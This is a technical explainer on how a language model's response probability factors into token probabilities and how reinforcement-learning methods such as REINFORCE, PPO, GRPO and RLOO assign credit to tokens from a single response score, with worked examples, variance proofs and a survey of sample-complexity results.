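# How a language model's response probability splits into tokens, and what this means for credit assignment in reinforcement learning

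## Tokens, probabilities and rewards

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol from a fixed list called the vocabulary. At each step, the model takes in the prompt and the tokens it has written so far (together, the prefix) and gives a probability for each token in the vocabulary. It then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the prefix, repeating until the response is complete.

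In reinforcement learning, a language model writes a response, a person or a program scores it, and an update to the network makes high-scoring responses more likely. The whole response, which may be thousands of tokens long, usually gets a single score, but the update has to change the probabilities of individual tokens. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each token contributed to the score.

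### How token probabilities make up a response probability

The network's raw output at each step is a list of numbers, one per vocabulary entry, known as logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$\pi(v \mid s) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

Here $s$ is the prefix, $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which concentrates sampling on likely tokens when it is low and spreads it more evenly when it is high. The vocabulary can be large. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts that of Meta's Llama-3 at 128,000 tokens. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, raising one token's probability lowers the total probability of the others. Because an exponential is never zero, every token has a nonzero probability at every step.

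One vocabulary entry adds no text. It is the end token, and when the model picks it the response is over. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the response, with the end token as $y_T$. The probability of the whole response, its sequence likelihood, is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

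This is the chain rule of probability, which requires no assumptions about language or neural networks. In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) write out the same factorisation for any probability distribution over strings, with a final factor for stopping. Every factor depends on the entire prefix, so the product does not mean that tokens are independent.

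Suppose someone asks a model whether it will rain tomorrow and the model answers "Probably not." It gave probability 0.5 to "Probably", 0.4 to "not" after "Probably", 0.9 to the full stop and 0.8 to the end token. The response then has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144. Its natural log probability is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities, −0.69 − 0.92 − 0.11 − 0.22 = −1.94.

Logarithms become necessary when responses get long. A response of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a likelihood of about $10^{-46}$, which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number to hold, but its natural logarithm is only about −105. Any particular long response is improbable, even if it is good and the model is fairly confident about each token, as it is here. Logarithms are also useful in training because the change in a response's log-probability is the sum of the changes at its tokens,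 so an update aimed at the whole response splits into one term per token.

Picking the most likely token at each step does not always produce the most likely response. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the most likely continuation has probability 0.5 after A but 0.9 after B. A model that always picks the most likely next token starts with A and produces a response of probability 0.30, missing the response that starts with B and has probability 0.36. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) states this as a general inequality and calls such misses search errors. Similarly, how much a token contributes to a response's score depends on what the model writes after it.

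### The end token and the length of a response

In the rain example, the three tokens "Probably", "not" and the full stop have a joint probability of 0.18. The end token follows them with probability 0.8, so the complete response has a probability of 0.144. The remaining 0.036 is shared among all the longer responses that start the same way, such as one that goes on to recommend an umbrella. At every step, the end token's probability determines how the model divides probability between stopping and continuing.

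Yang and colleagues contrast this with classic reinforcement learning, where the environment typically ends an episode because the agent has reached a goal, failed or run out of steps. A language model's policy sets its own episode length. If the end token had a constant 1% chance at each step, responses would average 100 tokens; at 2% they would average 50. In real models that chance varies enormously with the prefix, but any training signal that shifts it, on purpose or by accident, still changes how much the model writes.

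In practice, response length is also capped. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) uses a typical setup, in which generation stops at the end token or at a fixed maximum length, whichever comes first. A response cut off by the cap has no end-token factor in its likelihood. A cap can also be used to train the model to reason in fewer tokens. Yang and colleagues describe ThinkPrune, which gives zero reward to any response over a cutoff and lowers the cutoff from round to round.

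### One text, several token strings

All of these probabilities belong to token strings, and one text can correspond to a great many of them. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before training, cuts a given text the same way every time; researchers call the result the canonical tokenization. A model can write other spellings. The tokenizer of Llama 2 cuts the word "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", but "Tok", "en", "s" looks identical on the page, and Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, count 52 ways to spell that one word. Their paper's abstract has more than $10^{267}$. The probability of a text is the sum over all of its spellings:

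$$p(\text{text} \mid x) = \sum_{y \,:\, y \text{ decodes to the text}} \pi(y \mid x).$$

Geh and colleagues prove that computing this sum is #P-hard, so no efficient method is known for the general case. This usually matters little, because the canonical spelling tends to hold nearly all the probability. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) estimated the sum by sampling in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* and found that leaving out the alternatives changed the log-likelihood by at most 0.5% in most cases, with larger gaps for text full of long, complex words. The probability given to non-canonical spellings also seems to shrink as models get larger. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025), blocking the impossible next tokens improved the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model by roughly 0.0003 nats per byte, out of about 1.06, and the loss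 of a 7-billion-parameter model in the same family by 0.0002.

The canonical tokenization does not always have most of a string's probability. For the string "Hypnopaturist", Geh and colleagues report that the canonical tokenization had 0.04% of the probability and a different one had 99.5%. They also found that non-canonical tokenizations become more common as sampled text gets longer, mainly in code and in languages other than English. In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) had a model from Alibaba's Qwen family translate a sentence about a Brazilian river into German many times. Two of the translations were identical, but one used 26 tokens and the other 28. They also saw this effect in proprietary models, more often in minority languages.

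A reader would give those two translations the same score, but the model gave them different probabilities, split across different numbers of tokens. A policy update has to use the token sequence that the model actually sampled. Software that re-encodes the finished text first can credit tokens the model never sampled.

### Where the scores come from

Human judgement usually enters as a comparison. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. A reward model, trained on many such choices, then maps a prompt and a response to a single number $r(x, y)$. The standard link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ depends only on the difference in score:

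$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}}$$

Scores of 2 and 1 mean a 73% chance that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring response. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, so the loss for this pair is 0.31 if the annotator agreed with the ranking and 1.31 if not. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability and losses. Cai (2025) notes in *One Framework to Rule Them All* that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A reward-model score therefore has no meaningful zero, and is informative only when compared with scores for other responses to the same prompt. The formula also contains no individual tokens. The annotator judged two complete responses, and $r$ scores a complete response.

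*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model. The optimisation normally includes a KL penalty, which penalises the language model for moving its probabilities away from those of a frozen reference model. The length cap causes a problem because it cuts off some answers, and these are unlike the text the reward model was trained on. Lambert recommends scoring only responses that reach the end token and penalising the rest.

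For some tasks, a program can score the response. It can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, run code against unit tests, or check that the output has a required format. The reward is then often just 1 or 0. These verifiable rewards don't require a reward model, but if anything they provide even less information about individual tokens than a reward model's graded score.

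Process reward models give finer scores by grading each step of a solution. Yang and colleagues cite PRM800K, a dataset for which annotators marked every reasoning step by hand. Such annotation is expensive, which largely explains why one score per response is still usual.

### Policy, reward, advantage, credit

The terms of reinforcement learning carry over to language models fairly directly. The policy is the model itself, which gives each possible next token a probability given the prefix. The reward is the response's score. Reward alone is a poor guide to what to change, because nearly every response to an easy prompt earns a 1, so another 1 gives little information. Training methods therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, to get the advantage. If the model tries a maths problem four times and succeeds once, the average reward is 0.25. With that average as the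 baseline, the correct response has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25.

The update, a policy gradient, has the same shape in nearly every method that Lambert covers:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The gradient is the direction in the network's parameters $\theta$ that makes token $y_t$ more likely. The advantage $A_t$ sets how far to move in that direction, or in the opposite direction if $A_t$ is negative. Assigning credit means choosing the values of $A_t$. The simplest choice is a shared advantage, which uses the same number for every token in the response.

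A pass-or-fail reward gives a single bit of feedback on a whole response or episode, so it is a cruder signal when there are more tokens to credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a response to a grade-school maths problem is about 500 tokens long, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from AIME 2025, a competition for strong school students. Agents that browse, run tools and edit code routinely produce 100,000 tokens or more in one episode.

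### One action or thousands of actions

Reinforcement learning theory can describe this in two ways. The first treats the whole response as a single action. The model receives a prompt, responds, and gets a reward, and its response has no effect on which prompt comes next. This setup is called a contextual bandit. Since there is only one action to credit, it is natural to give every token in the response the same advantage.

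The other way treats each token as an action in a Markov decision process, a chain of decisions in which every action leads to a new state. The state is the prefix, and the action appends a token to it. Reward is zero until the end. Yang and colleagues stress how unusual this process is for reinforcement learning, because the prefix and the chosen token fully determine the next state. The only randomness is in how the policy chooses tokens.

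The token-level framing gives each prefix a value, which is the reward the policy can expect if it continues from there. If there are no intermediate rewards, a token's advantage is the value of the prefix after it minus the value of the prefix before it. Suppose a policy solves some problem half the time. In one attempt, it starts soundly but then miscopies a number, after which only one continuation in ten recovers, and the final answer is wrong. A bandit-style method with a baseline of 0.5 gives every token −0.5, including those in the sound opening. Exact token-level advantages would be 0 for the opening, −0.4 for the miscopied number and −0.1 in total for everything after it. These also add up to −0.5, but most of the penalty falls on the miscopied number. The training process isn't given prefix values, so a value network has to learn them or the method has to estimate them by generating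 many continuations.

The two best-known algorithms differ in how they assign credit to tokens. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits the size of each update and usually trains a value network to compute a separate advantage for each token. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to one prompt, compares their rewards and gives every token in a response the same advantage.

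Cai argues that the bandit framing accurately describes the problem and that token-level language has misled people. Prompts come independently from a fixed dataset, and no response influences the next prompt, so the feature that makes full reinforcement learning hard is missing. Cai also works through the token-by-token derivation and arrives back at the bandit gradient, provided the reward depends on the full response. The algebra is right, so both framings pursue the same objective. But they need not be equally useful, because two methods can agree on average and still differ greatly in how noisy their updates are. Within a response, each token also determines the prefix that the model continues from. Cai's case is weaker still for agents. Zhang describes their episodes as a series of turns, between which a tool or web page returns something the model did not write and could not fully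 predict.

The token-level framing also introduces a discount factor $\gamma$, which shrinks rewards that arrive later. Nearly all language-model training leaves it at 1. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and a reward only at the end, the first token of a 1,000-token response would be credited with about 37% of the reward, and the first token of a 10,000-token response with less than 0.005%. This would create a strong and mostly unintended preference for short answers, although Yang and colleagues suggest that mild discounting might be a neat way to control length.

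### From REINFORCE to checkable answers

The shared advantage is older than neural language models. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, considered networks of randomly firing units that all receive the same scalar reward. In the REINFORCE rule, each weight changes by the product of three factors: a learning rate, the reward minus a baseline, and the gradient of the log-probability of the unit's output. Williams proved that the average change never points away from higher expected reward. An episodic version covers tasks where a single reward arrives after $k$ time steps. It adds up the gradients over the steps and multiplies the total by the reward minus the baseline. If the time steps are tokens, this is roughly the update above with a shared advantage. Williams described such tasks as having a temporal credit-assignment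 component, and gave no analysis of which baseline works best.

Ranzato and colleagues, at Facebook, applied REINFORCE to text generation in 2015. Models of the time learned to predict the next word of a human-written sentence, but researchers graded them on whole outputs, for example with BLEU, which measures the overlap between a translation and a reference. Plain REINFORCE from a random start never converged within a reasonable time, as one would expect with a vocabulary of around 10,000 words. Their method, MIXER, began with a model already trained on next-word prediction, applied REINFORCE only to the last two or three words of each sentence, and then gradually extended it towards the start. The German-to-English translation score rose from 17.74 to 20.73. Researchers soon used both framings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an overview, describes how Bahdanau and colleagues next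 introduced a critic network that predicts the value of each token. Cai traces the work of researchers in interactive translation, who had only sparse and noisy ratings from users and treated a full translated sentence as one bandit action.

In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT used PPO with a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Yang and colleagues date the use of reinforcement learning on language models at scale from this work. Zhang estimates that responses were then about 500 tokens long, and PPO's value network handled credit assignment largely implicitly. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, popularised training on checkable answers. It used GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage, and its responses could exceed 30,000 tokens. Methods without a value network have dominated since, even as responses have kept growing. By July 2026, Zhang had counted 56 papers whose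 main contribution was a new way to assign credit in language models.

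## Proofs for a model trained on its own fresh samples

Training is on-policy when every response in an update is sampled from the current model. Results are easiest to prove in this case, and most of the proofs need little more than the chain rule and the fact that probabilities sum to 1.

### From one score to an update for every token

Write $R(y)$ for the score of response $y$. Training tries to raise the expected score, averaged over everything the model might write:

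$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y), \qquad \nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Only the probabilities depend on the parameters $\theta$, so only they have a gradient. Computing the sum directly is hopeless, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about $10^{51}$ strings of just ten tokens. An identity from calculus gets around this. The derivative of $\log f$ is the derivative of $f$ divided by $f$, so $\nabla \pi = \pi \,\nabla \log \pi$. Substituting this gives

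$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses. A single sampled response therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, meaning one that may be far off in any particular case but is correct on average. This is the step that requires fresh samples. Splitting the log-probability into one term per token then gives

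$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. The score of the whole response now multiplies the gradient of every token. Nothing in the derivation assumes that the tokens contributed equally to the score.

The token-level framing leads to the same formula. It multiplies each token's gradient by the reward-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards from that token onwards, $G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$. If the only reward comes at the end, then $G_t = R(y)$ for every $t$, so the whole-response and per-token estimators are equal for every sample, not just on average.

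### Terms that drop out

When an agent uses tools, the probability of its transcript has an extra factor for each piece of text that a tool inserts, given everything before it. Taking logarithms turns these factors into separate terms, which have zero gradient because a search engine's output, given the query, does not depend on the model's parameters. Lambert derives this for any environment, and training code implements it with a mask that keeps only the tokens the model wrote. The model still conditions on the inserted text when it generates later tokens. Without the mask, the model would learn to imitate whatever web pages turned up in successful episodes, and since it did not sample those pages, the extra term would not average to zero.

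For tokens the model did sample, a different fact does most of the work. At any prefix $s$, the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability averages to zero:

$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s) = \sum_v \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(v \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Multiplying this by any number the prefix already determines still gives zero. Rewards earned before a token are numbers of this kind. If a process reward model has already given a point for the first step of a proof, no token in the fifth step can change that point, and including it in the fifth step's score adds noise without changing the average. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, for $T$ independent rewards of equal variance, using only later rewards roughly halves the reward noise over the response. With one final reward, this doesn't reduce the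 noise, because there are no earlier rewards to remove.

For the same reason, subtracting a baseline $b$ from $R$ leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the token in question or anything after it. The baseline may depend on the prompt or on the whole prefix, as a value network's prediction does. A KL penalty folded into the reward depends on $\theta$ directly, which adds a term to the gradient, but that term also averages to zero.

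### Comparing responses to the same prompt

Without a value network, the natural baseline is the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples $G$ responses and uses the mean reward of the other $G-1$ as the baseline for each one. Because those other responses are sampled independently of it, the gradient estimate remains unbiased.

GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group, which includes the response's own reward. This breaks the condition on baselines but does no harm. Lambert shows that the leave-one-out advantage equals the group-mean advantage multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the group size. With one correct response in four, leave-one-out gives advantages of +1 and −0.33, while the group mean gives +0.75 and −0.25. The update direction is the same, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference in size.

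GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and this does change what training optimises. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out the effect for pass-or-fail rewards in large groups. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big).$$

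So GRPO raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, whereas Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, raises the average success rate. Under GRPO, a small improvement on a prompt that the model solves 1% or 99% of the time counts about five times as much as the same improvement at 50%.

The extra weight is much smaller in practice because groups are small. With eight responses per prompt, a direct calculation gives a factor of about 1.4 for prompts with a 1% success rate, because 92% of their groups contain no correct response and produce no update. The extra weight also may not be a flaw. Lambert points out that removing the division reduces the weight of prompts where only one or two samples are correct, and these may be the most useful ones to learn from.

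Dividing by the group's standard deviation looks worse for graded scores. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation models, proves that after the division the squared advantages in a group add up to $G-1$, however small the differences in reward were. Suppose a reward model scores seven responses at 2.00 and one at 2.01. Their advantages are −0.35 and +2.47, the same as if one response had been right and seven wrong. If the gap of 0.01 is only error in the reward model, training makes a full-sized update on noise. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoids this, because a group with tiny differences then keeps tiny advantages.

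Discarding groups in which every response is right or every response is wrong adds another bias. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that, in the remaining groups, correct responses to very easy prompts get too large an advantage on average, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not fix this. With groups of eight and a success rate of 90%, a correct response's true advantage is 0.1, but subtracting the group mean gives an average of about 0.17 in the remaining groups.

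Discarding these groups does less practical harm than it might seem, at least without the division. Their advantages were all zero, so removing them only rescales a prompt's average update. If the trainer replaces them with groups for other randomly drawn prompts, even the relative weights of the prompts stay the same. But if it resamples the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, this 90% prompt would get about 1.8 times its proper weight.

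### A token that does not matter

The drawback of a shared advantage is easiest to see in a model that writes two tokens. Each token is A or B with probability 0.5, and each position has its own logit. Increasing the logit makes A more likely. The gradient of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to its logit is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The reward is 1 if the first token is A and 0 otherwise, and the baseline is 0.5.

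| First token | Second token | Reward | Shared advantage | Update to first logit | Update to second logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| A | B | 1 | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| B | A | 0 | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| B | B | 0 | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The first logit gets an update of +0.25 in every sample, which is the true gradient. The second logit's true gradient is 0, and its updates average to 0, but each sample still changes it by +0.25 or −0.25. A correct per-token advantage would be ±0.5 for the first token and 0 for the second, because the second token never changes the expected reward. With that advantage, the first logit would get the same updates and the second would get none.

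The baseline matters here too, because reward-model scores have no meaningful zero. The same preferences could be scored 101 and 100. With no baseline, each sample would then push the first logit by +50.5 or −50. These pushes still average +0.25, but detecting that average would take very many samples. Each sample would also push the second logit by about 50 in either direction.

If we lengthen the response to 1,000 tokens, of which only the first matters, the useful part of the update is still 0.25, but the noise in the other 999 logits has a combined length of $0.25\sqrt{999}$, or about 7.9. Averaging over samples shrinks the noise but not the useful part, and it takes about 1,000 samples to make them equal.

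This is less damaging than it looks because the signal adds up while the noise partly cancels. Over 100 small updates at roughly constant probabilities, the first logit moves by 100 steps of 0.25, while an irrelevant logit typically drifts by about ten. But in real networks all the tokens share the same parameters, so noise from one token can disturb the probabilities of another.

### Noise and response length

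In general, the update from one sample is a sum of terms $g_t = (R-b)\,s_t$, where $s_t$ is short for token $t$'s gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. Its variance expands as

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_t g_t\Big) = \sum_t \mathrm{Var}(g_t) + 2\sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Cov}(g_i, g_j).$$

There are $T$ variances and $T(T-1)/2$ covariances, so a response of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs of tokens whose terms might be correlated.

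These pairs led to a public mistake in May 2026. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang*, an interview about rebuilding the Go program AlphaGo, Jang, a former Google robotics researcher, said that language-model training treats a whole response as one action because splitting it into many actions would introduce correlations between them and make the variance grow quadratically with their number.

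Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, retracted this claim on 19 May. With one final reward, the two framings give the same estimator, so they are equally noisy. With a reward for each token, the multi-step version is less noisy because it can ignore past rewards. The covariances depend on the length of the response, and neither framing removes them. Jang's revised explanation is that laboratories score whole responses because good per-token rewards are hard to obtain.

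The correction still describes the variance as growing with $T^2$ in the worst case, where every pair of tokens has a positive covariance. That is right as a count of terms, but a pass-or-fail reward rules such growth out if the individual token gradients stay bounded. Suppose $R-b$ always lies between −1 and 1. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_t g_t\Big) \le \mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_t s_t\Big\|^2 = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\,\|s_t\|^2.$$

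The cross terms vanish because the prefix before token $j$ fixes every earlier $s_i$, while $s_j$ averages to zero given that prefix. The total is therefore at most proportional to $T$, and the typical size of the noise grows with $\sqrt{T}$. Li and colleagues compare this growth to that of a random walk. The total can grow quadratically or faster only if the reward's scale increases with length, for example when the reward is a sum of $T$ token rewards.

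Length is only a rough guide to the noise in a particular response, since tokens differ so much in the size of their gradients. Li and colleagues approximate $\|s_t\|^2$ by the squared gradient with respect to the logits, which is

$$1 - 2\pi(y_t) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2.$$

This measure is 0.5 for a choice between two equally likely tokens and at most 0.0002 for a token with probability 0.99, so one evenly split choice counts as much as at least 2,500 of these near-certain tokens. In their training runs on maths problems, responses of equal length differed widely on this measure, and longer responses to the same prompt tended to score lower.

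This also means that the expected reward is not quite the best baseline. Minimising $\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\,\|S\|^2\big]$, where $S$ is the sum of the token gradients, gives

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\|S\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|S\|^2\big]}.$$

This is an average of the rewards that gives more weight to responses with larger gradients. If half the responses are correct and their squared gradients are three times as large as those of the wrong ones, the best baseline is 0.75 rather than 0.5.

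Li and colleagues' method uses a separate baseline at each token position, weighted by the gradients accumulated up to that point. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it reached a peak score of 30.3 on AIME 2025, compared with 25.3 for GRPO, and groups of four responses did about as well as groups of 32. They prove the method is unbiased for the exact baseline, but in practice they estimate the baseline from the group, including the response being credited. Because the weights depend on that response's own tokens, the resulting bias isn't a simple rescaling, as it is for the group mean. It may not be negligible with groups of four, though the runs were still more stable.

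### Hidden token rewards

People who read a response often feel that particular words made it good or bad. One might then expect a single score to throw away information that training needs. He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, prove that on average it doesn't, under one condition. Suppose each token has a true but unknown reward $r(x, y_{<t}, y_t)$, and the response score is their sum. With no discounting, the condition is

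$$R(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x, y_{<t}, y_t).$$

Their trajectory policy gradient theorem states that the response score alone then gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient that the true token rewards would give. The proof reverses the reward-to-go argument. The ideal multiplier for token $t$ is the sum of the true rewards from $t$ onwards. Adding the rewards before $t$ doesn't change the average gradient estimate, because the prefix already determines them, and the total is then the response score. GRPO, RLOO and PPO can therefore all learn from the token rewards without measuring them.

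Some set of token rewards always satisfies the condition, because any score can be written as a sum of token rewards, for example by assigning all of it to the end token. But these may not be the rewards people care about. If an annotator misses a false claim in the middle of a long answer, the score leaves out the penalty the claim deserved, and averaging won't restore it. The theorem also doesn't show which tokens earned the score, because two sets of token rewards with the same total for every response produce the same gradient.

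The title is also stronger than an unbiasedness result can support. In the two-token example, the theorem holds exactly, but the second logit still gets a useless push in every sample. He and colleagues acknowledge this gap, noting that GRPO uses the baseline for the start of the response at every position, although good and bad prefixes lead to very different expected scores. They conjecture that PPO should have smoother gradients if its value network is accurate. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) similarly argues that, for agents, a baseline shared over the whole episode becomes inaccurate as tool calls accumulate. He and colleagues also describe dividing by the standard deviation as little more than a change of learning rate. This is right when all prompts have the same divisor, but GRPO's divisor varies from prompt to prompt.

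### Totals against step-by-step scores

An unbiased estimate can still need an impractical number of samples. Researchers in a separate branch of theory study how many samples any method would need with only total scores, and how many with a score for every step.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study this for stored data, where an earlier policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$ has produced $n$ episodes of $H$ steps and only the total score of each is available. Their method fits a per-step reward model whose sums match the totals as closely as possible, and then treats its outputs as step scores. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted model's estimate of any policy's expected reward is off by at most a constant times

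$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward models, one of which must be correct, and total rewards must lie between 0 and 1. The coverage coefficient $C_{\text{sa}}$ is the largest factor by which the new policy visits any state-action pair more often than $\pi_{\text{off}}$ did. Methods with step-by-step scores depend on the same coefficient, so Jia and colleagues conclude that total scores are statistically no worse, up to polynomial factors in $H$.

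A fitted model could overrate one step, underrate another by the same amount, and still get every total right. The proof rules this out for states that many paths pass through. If several paths lead into a state and several lead out, the errors before and after it would have to cancel for every pairing of a path in with a path out, which is possible only if the error on each side is nearly constant across paths.

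In a language model, however, a state is the full prefix, so exactly one path leads to it. Jia and colleagues note that in the token-level setting $C_{\text{sa}}$ essentially becomes the ratio between the probabilities of whole responses. If the new policy makes each token of some response 1.1 times as likely, the ratio reaches about $10^{41}$ after 1,000 tokens. The formal comparison still holds because step-by-step methods have the same coefficient in their guarantees, but at that size neither guarantee is useful. The polynomial factors are also large. The number of episodes the bound requires grows with $H^3$, so going from 500 tokens to 23,000 multiplies it by nearly 100,000. This is an upper bound, and real training may need far fewer episodes.

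The same paper also has a result about step scores that developers construct from outcomes. Developers can choose any fixed policy $\mu$ and reward each action with its advantage under $\mu$. The best policy under these rewards is also the best under the original ones, because the advantages along another policy's episodes add up, on average, to that policy's expected reward minus $\mu$'s. Rewarding each action with the expected final score after it, without subtracting the value before it, doesn't have this guarantee. This method counts the same expected reward again at every step, and Jia and colleagues prove that it can lead to a worse policy.

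For a learner that collects its own episodes, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after about

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number $d$ measures the complexity of the functions the learner can represent. These must include the true reward and value functions, and must also satisfy a technical condition known as Bellman completeness. The condition is unnecessary when each action fully determines the next state, as in text generation without tools. Results of the same form hold when the feedback is a preference between two episodes. In the general case, Chen and colleagues fit the reward and value functions jointly. They show that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail no matter how many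 episodes the learner collects.

The coverability coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well a single distribution over states and actions can cover everything the allowed policies might do. For language models, its size depends almost entirely on how far training may move the policy. If a policy could put all its probability on any one response, the coefficient would be as large as the number of possible responses. If no allowed policy makes any prefix more than 100 times as likely as the starting model does, the coefficient is at most 100. So the theory is encouraging mainly for training that reweights responses a pretrained model already produces reasonably often.

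Learning from total scores can also take exponentially more episodes than learning from step scores. Chen and colleagues construct a family of problems with only two steps and known transitions, in which the reward depends on $d$ unknown numbers. With a score for each step, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough. With only the total, any algorithm needs a number of episodes exponential in $d$ even to get within 0.1 of the best policy. The step scores have a structure that makes the unknown numbers easy to find, and adding the scores together hides it. Long responses can't be the cause, since there are only two steps.

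### Bits per response

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) uses a cruder argument based on the amount of information in the training signal. In supervised learning, every token of a training text provides information, whereas policy-gradient training provides information about a response only through its advantage, which carries a roughly constant number of bits however long the response is. With thousands of tokens per response, a model would then absorb about 1,000 times less information per token from reinforcement learning than from supervised learning.

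Thinking Machines used this argument to explain an experiment with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on to each weight matrix. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 samples each. At one bit per sample, this is 320,000 bits, while the smallest possible set of add-ons for that model has 3 million parameters. Training only these add-ons worked as well as training all the weights. This result fits the argument but doesn't establish it, since small add-ons might suffice for other reasons.

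A pass-or-fail score often provides less than one bit. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average is

$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 at 50% but only 0.08 at 1%. A graded score from a reward model could carry more, although part of that would be the reward model's own error. For comparison, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of weight capacity for every token of its training data. By that measure, a training text of 10,000 tokens corresponds to 30,000 bits, and a pass-or-fail response of the same length to at most one.

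*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes the success of reinforcement learning as puzzling in light of such arguments. The counting argument doesn't prove, as some people think, that reinforcement learning can only bring out behaviours the base model already has. It limits how much the model can learn from the scores about what earns reward, but a little of this information can change a lot of behaviour. For example, a model needs only about ten bits to pick the best of 1,000 strategies it already uses occasionally, but that choice could alter every response it writes.

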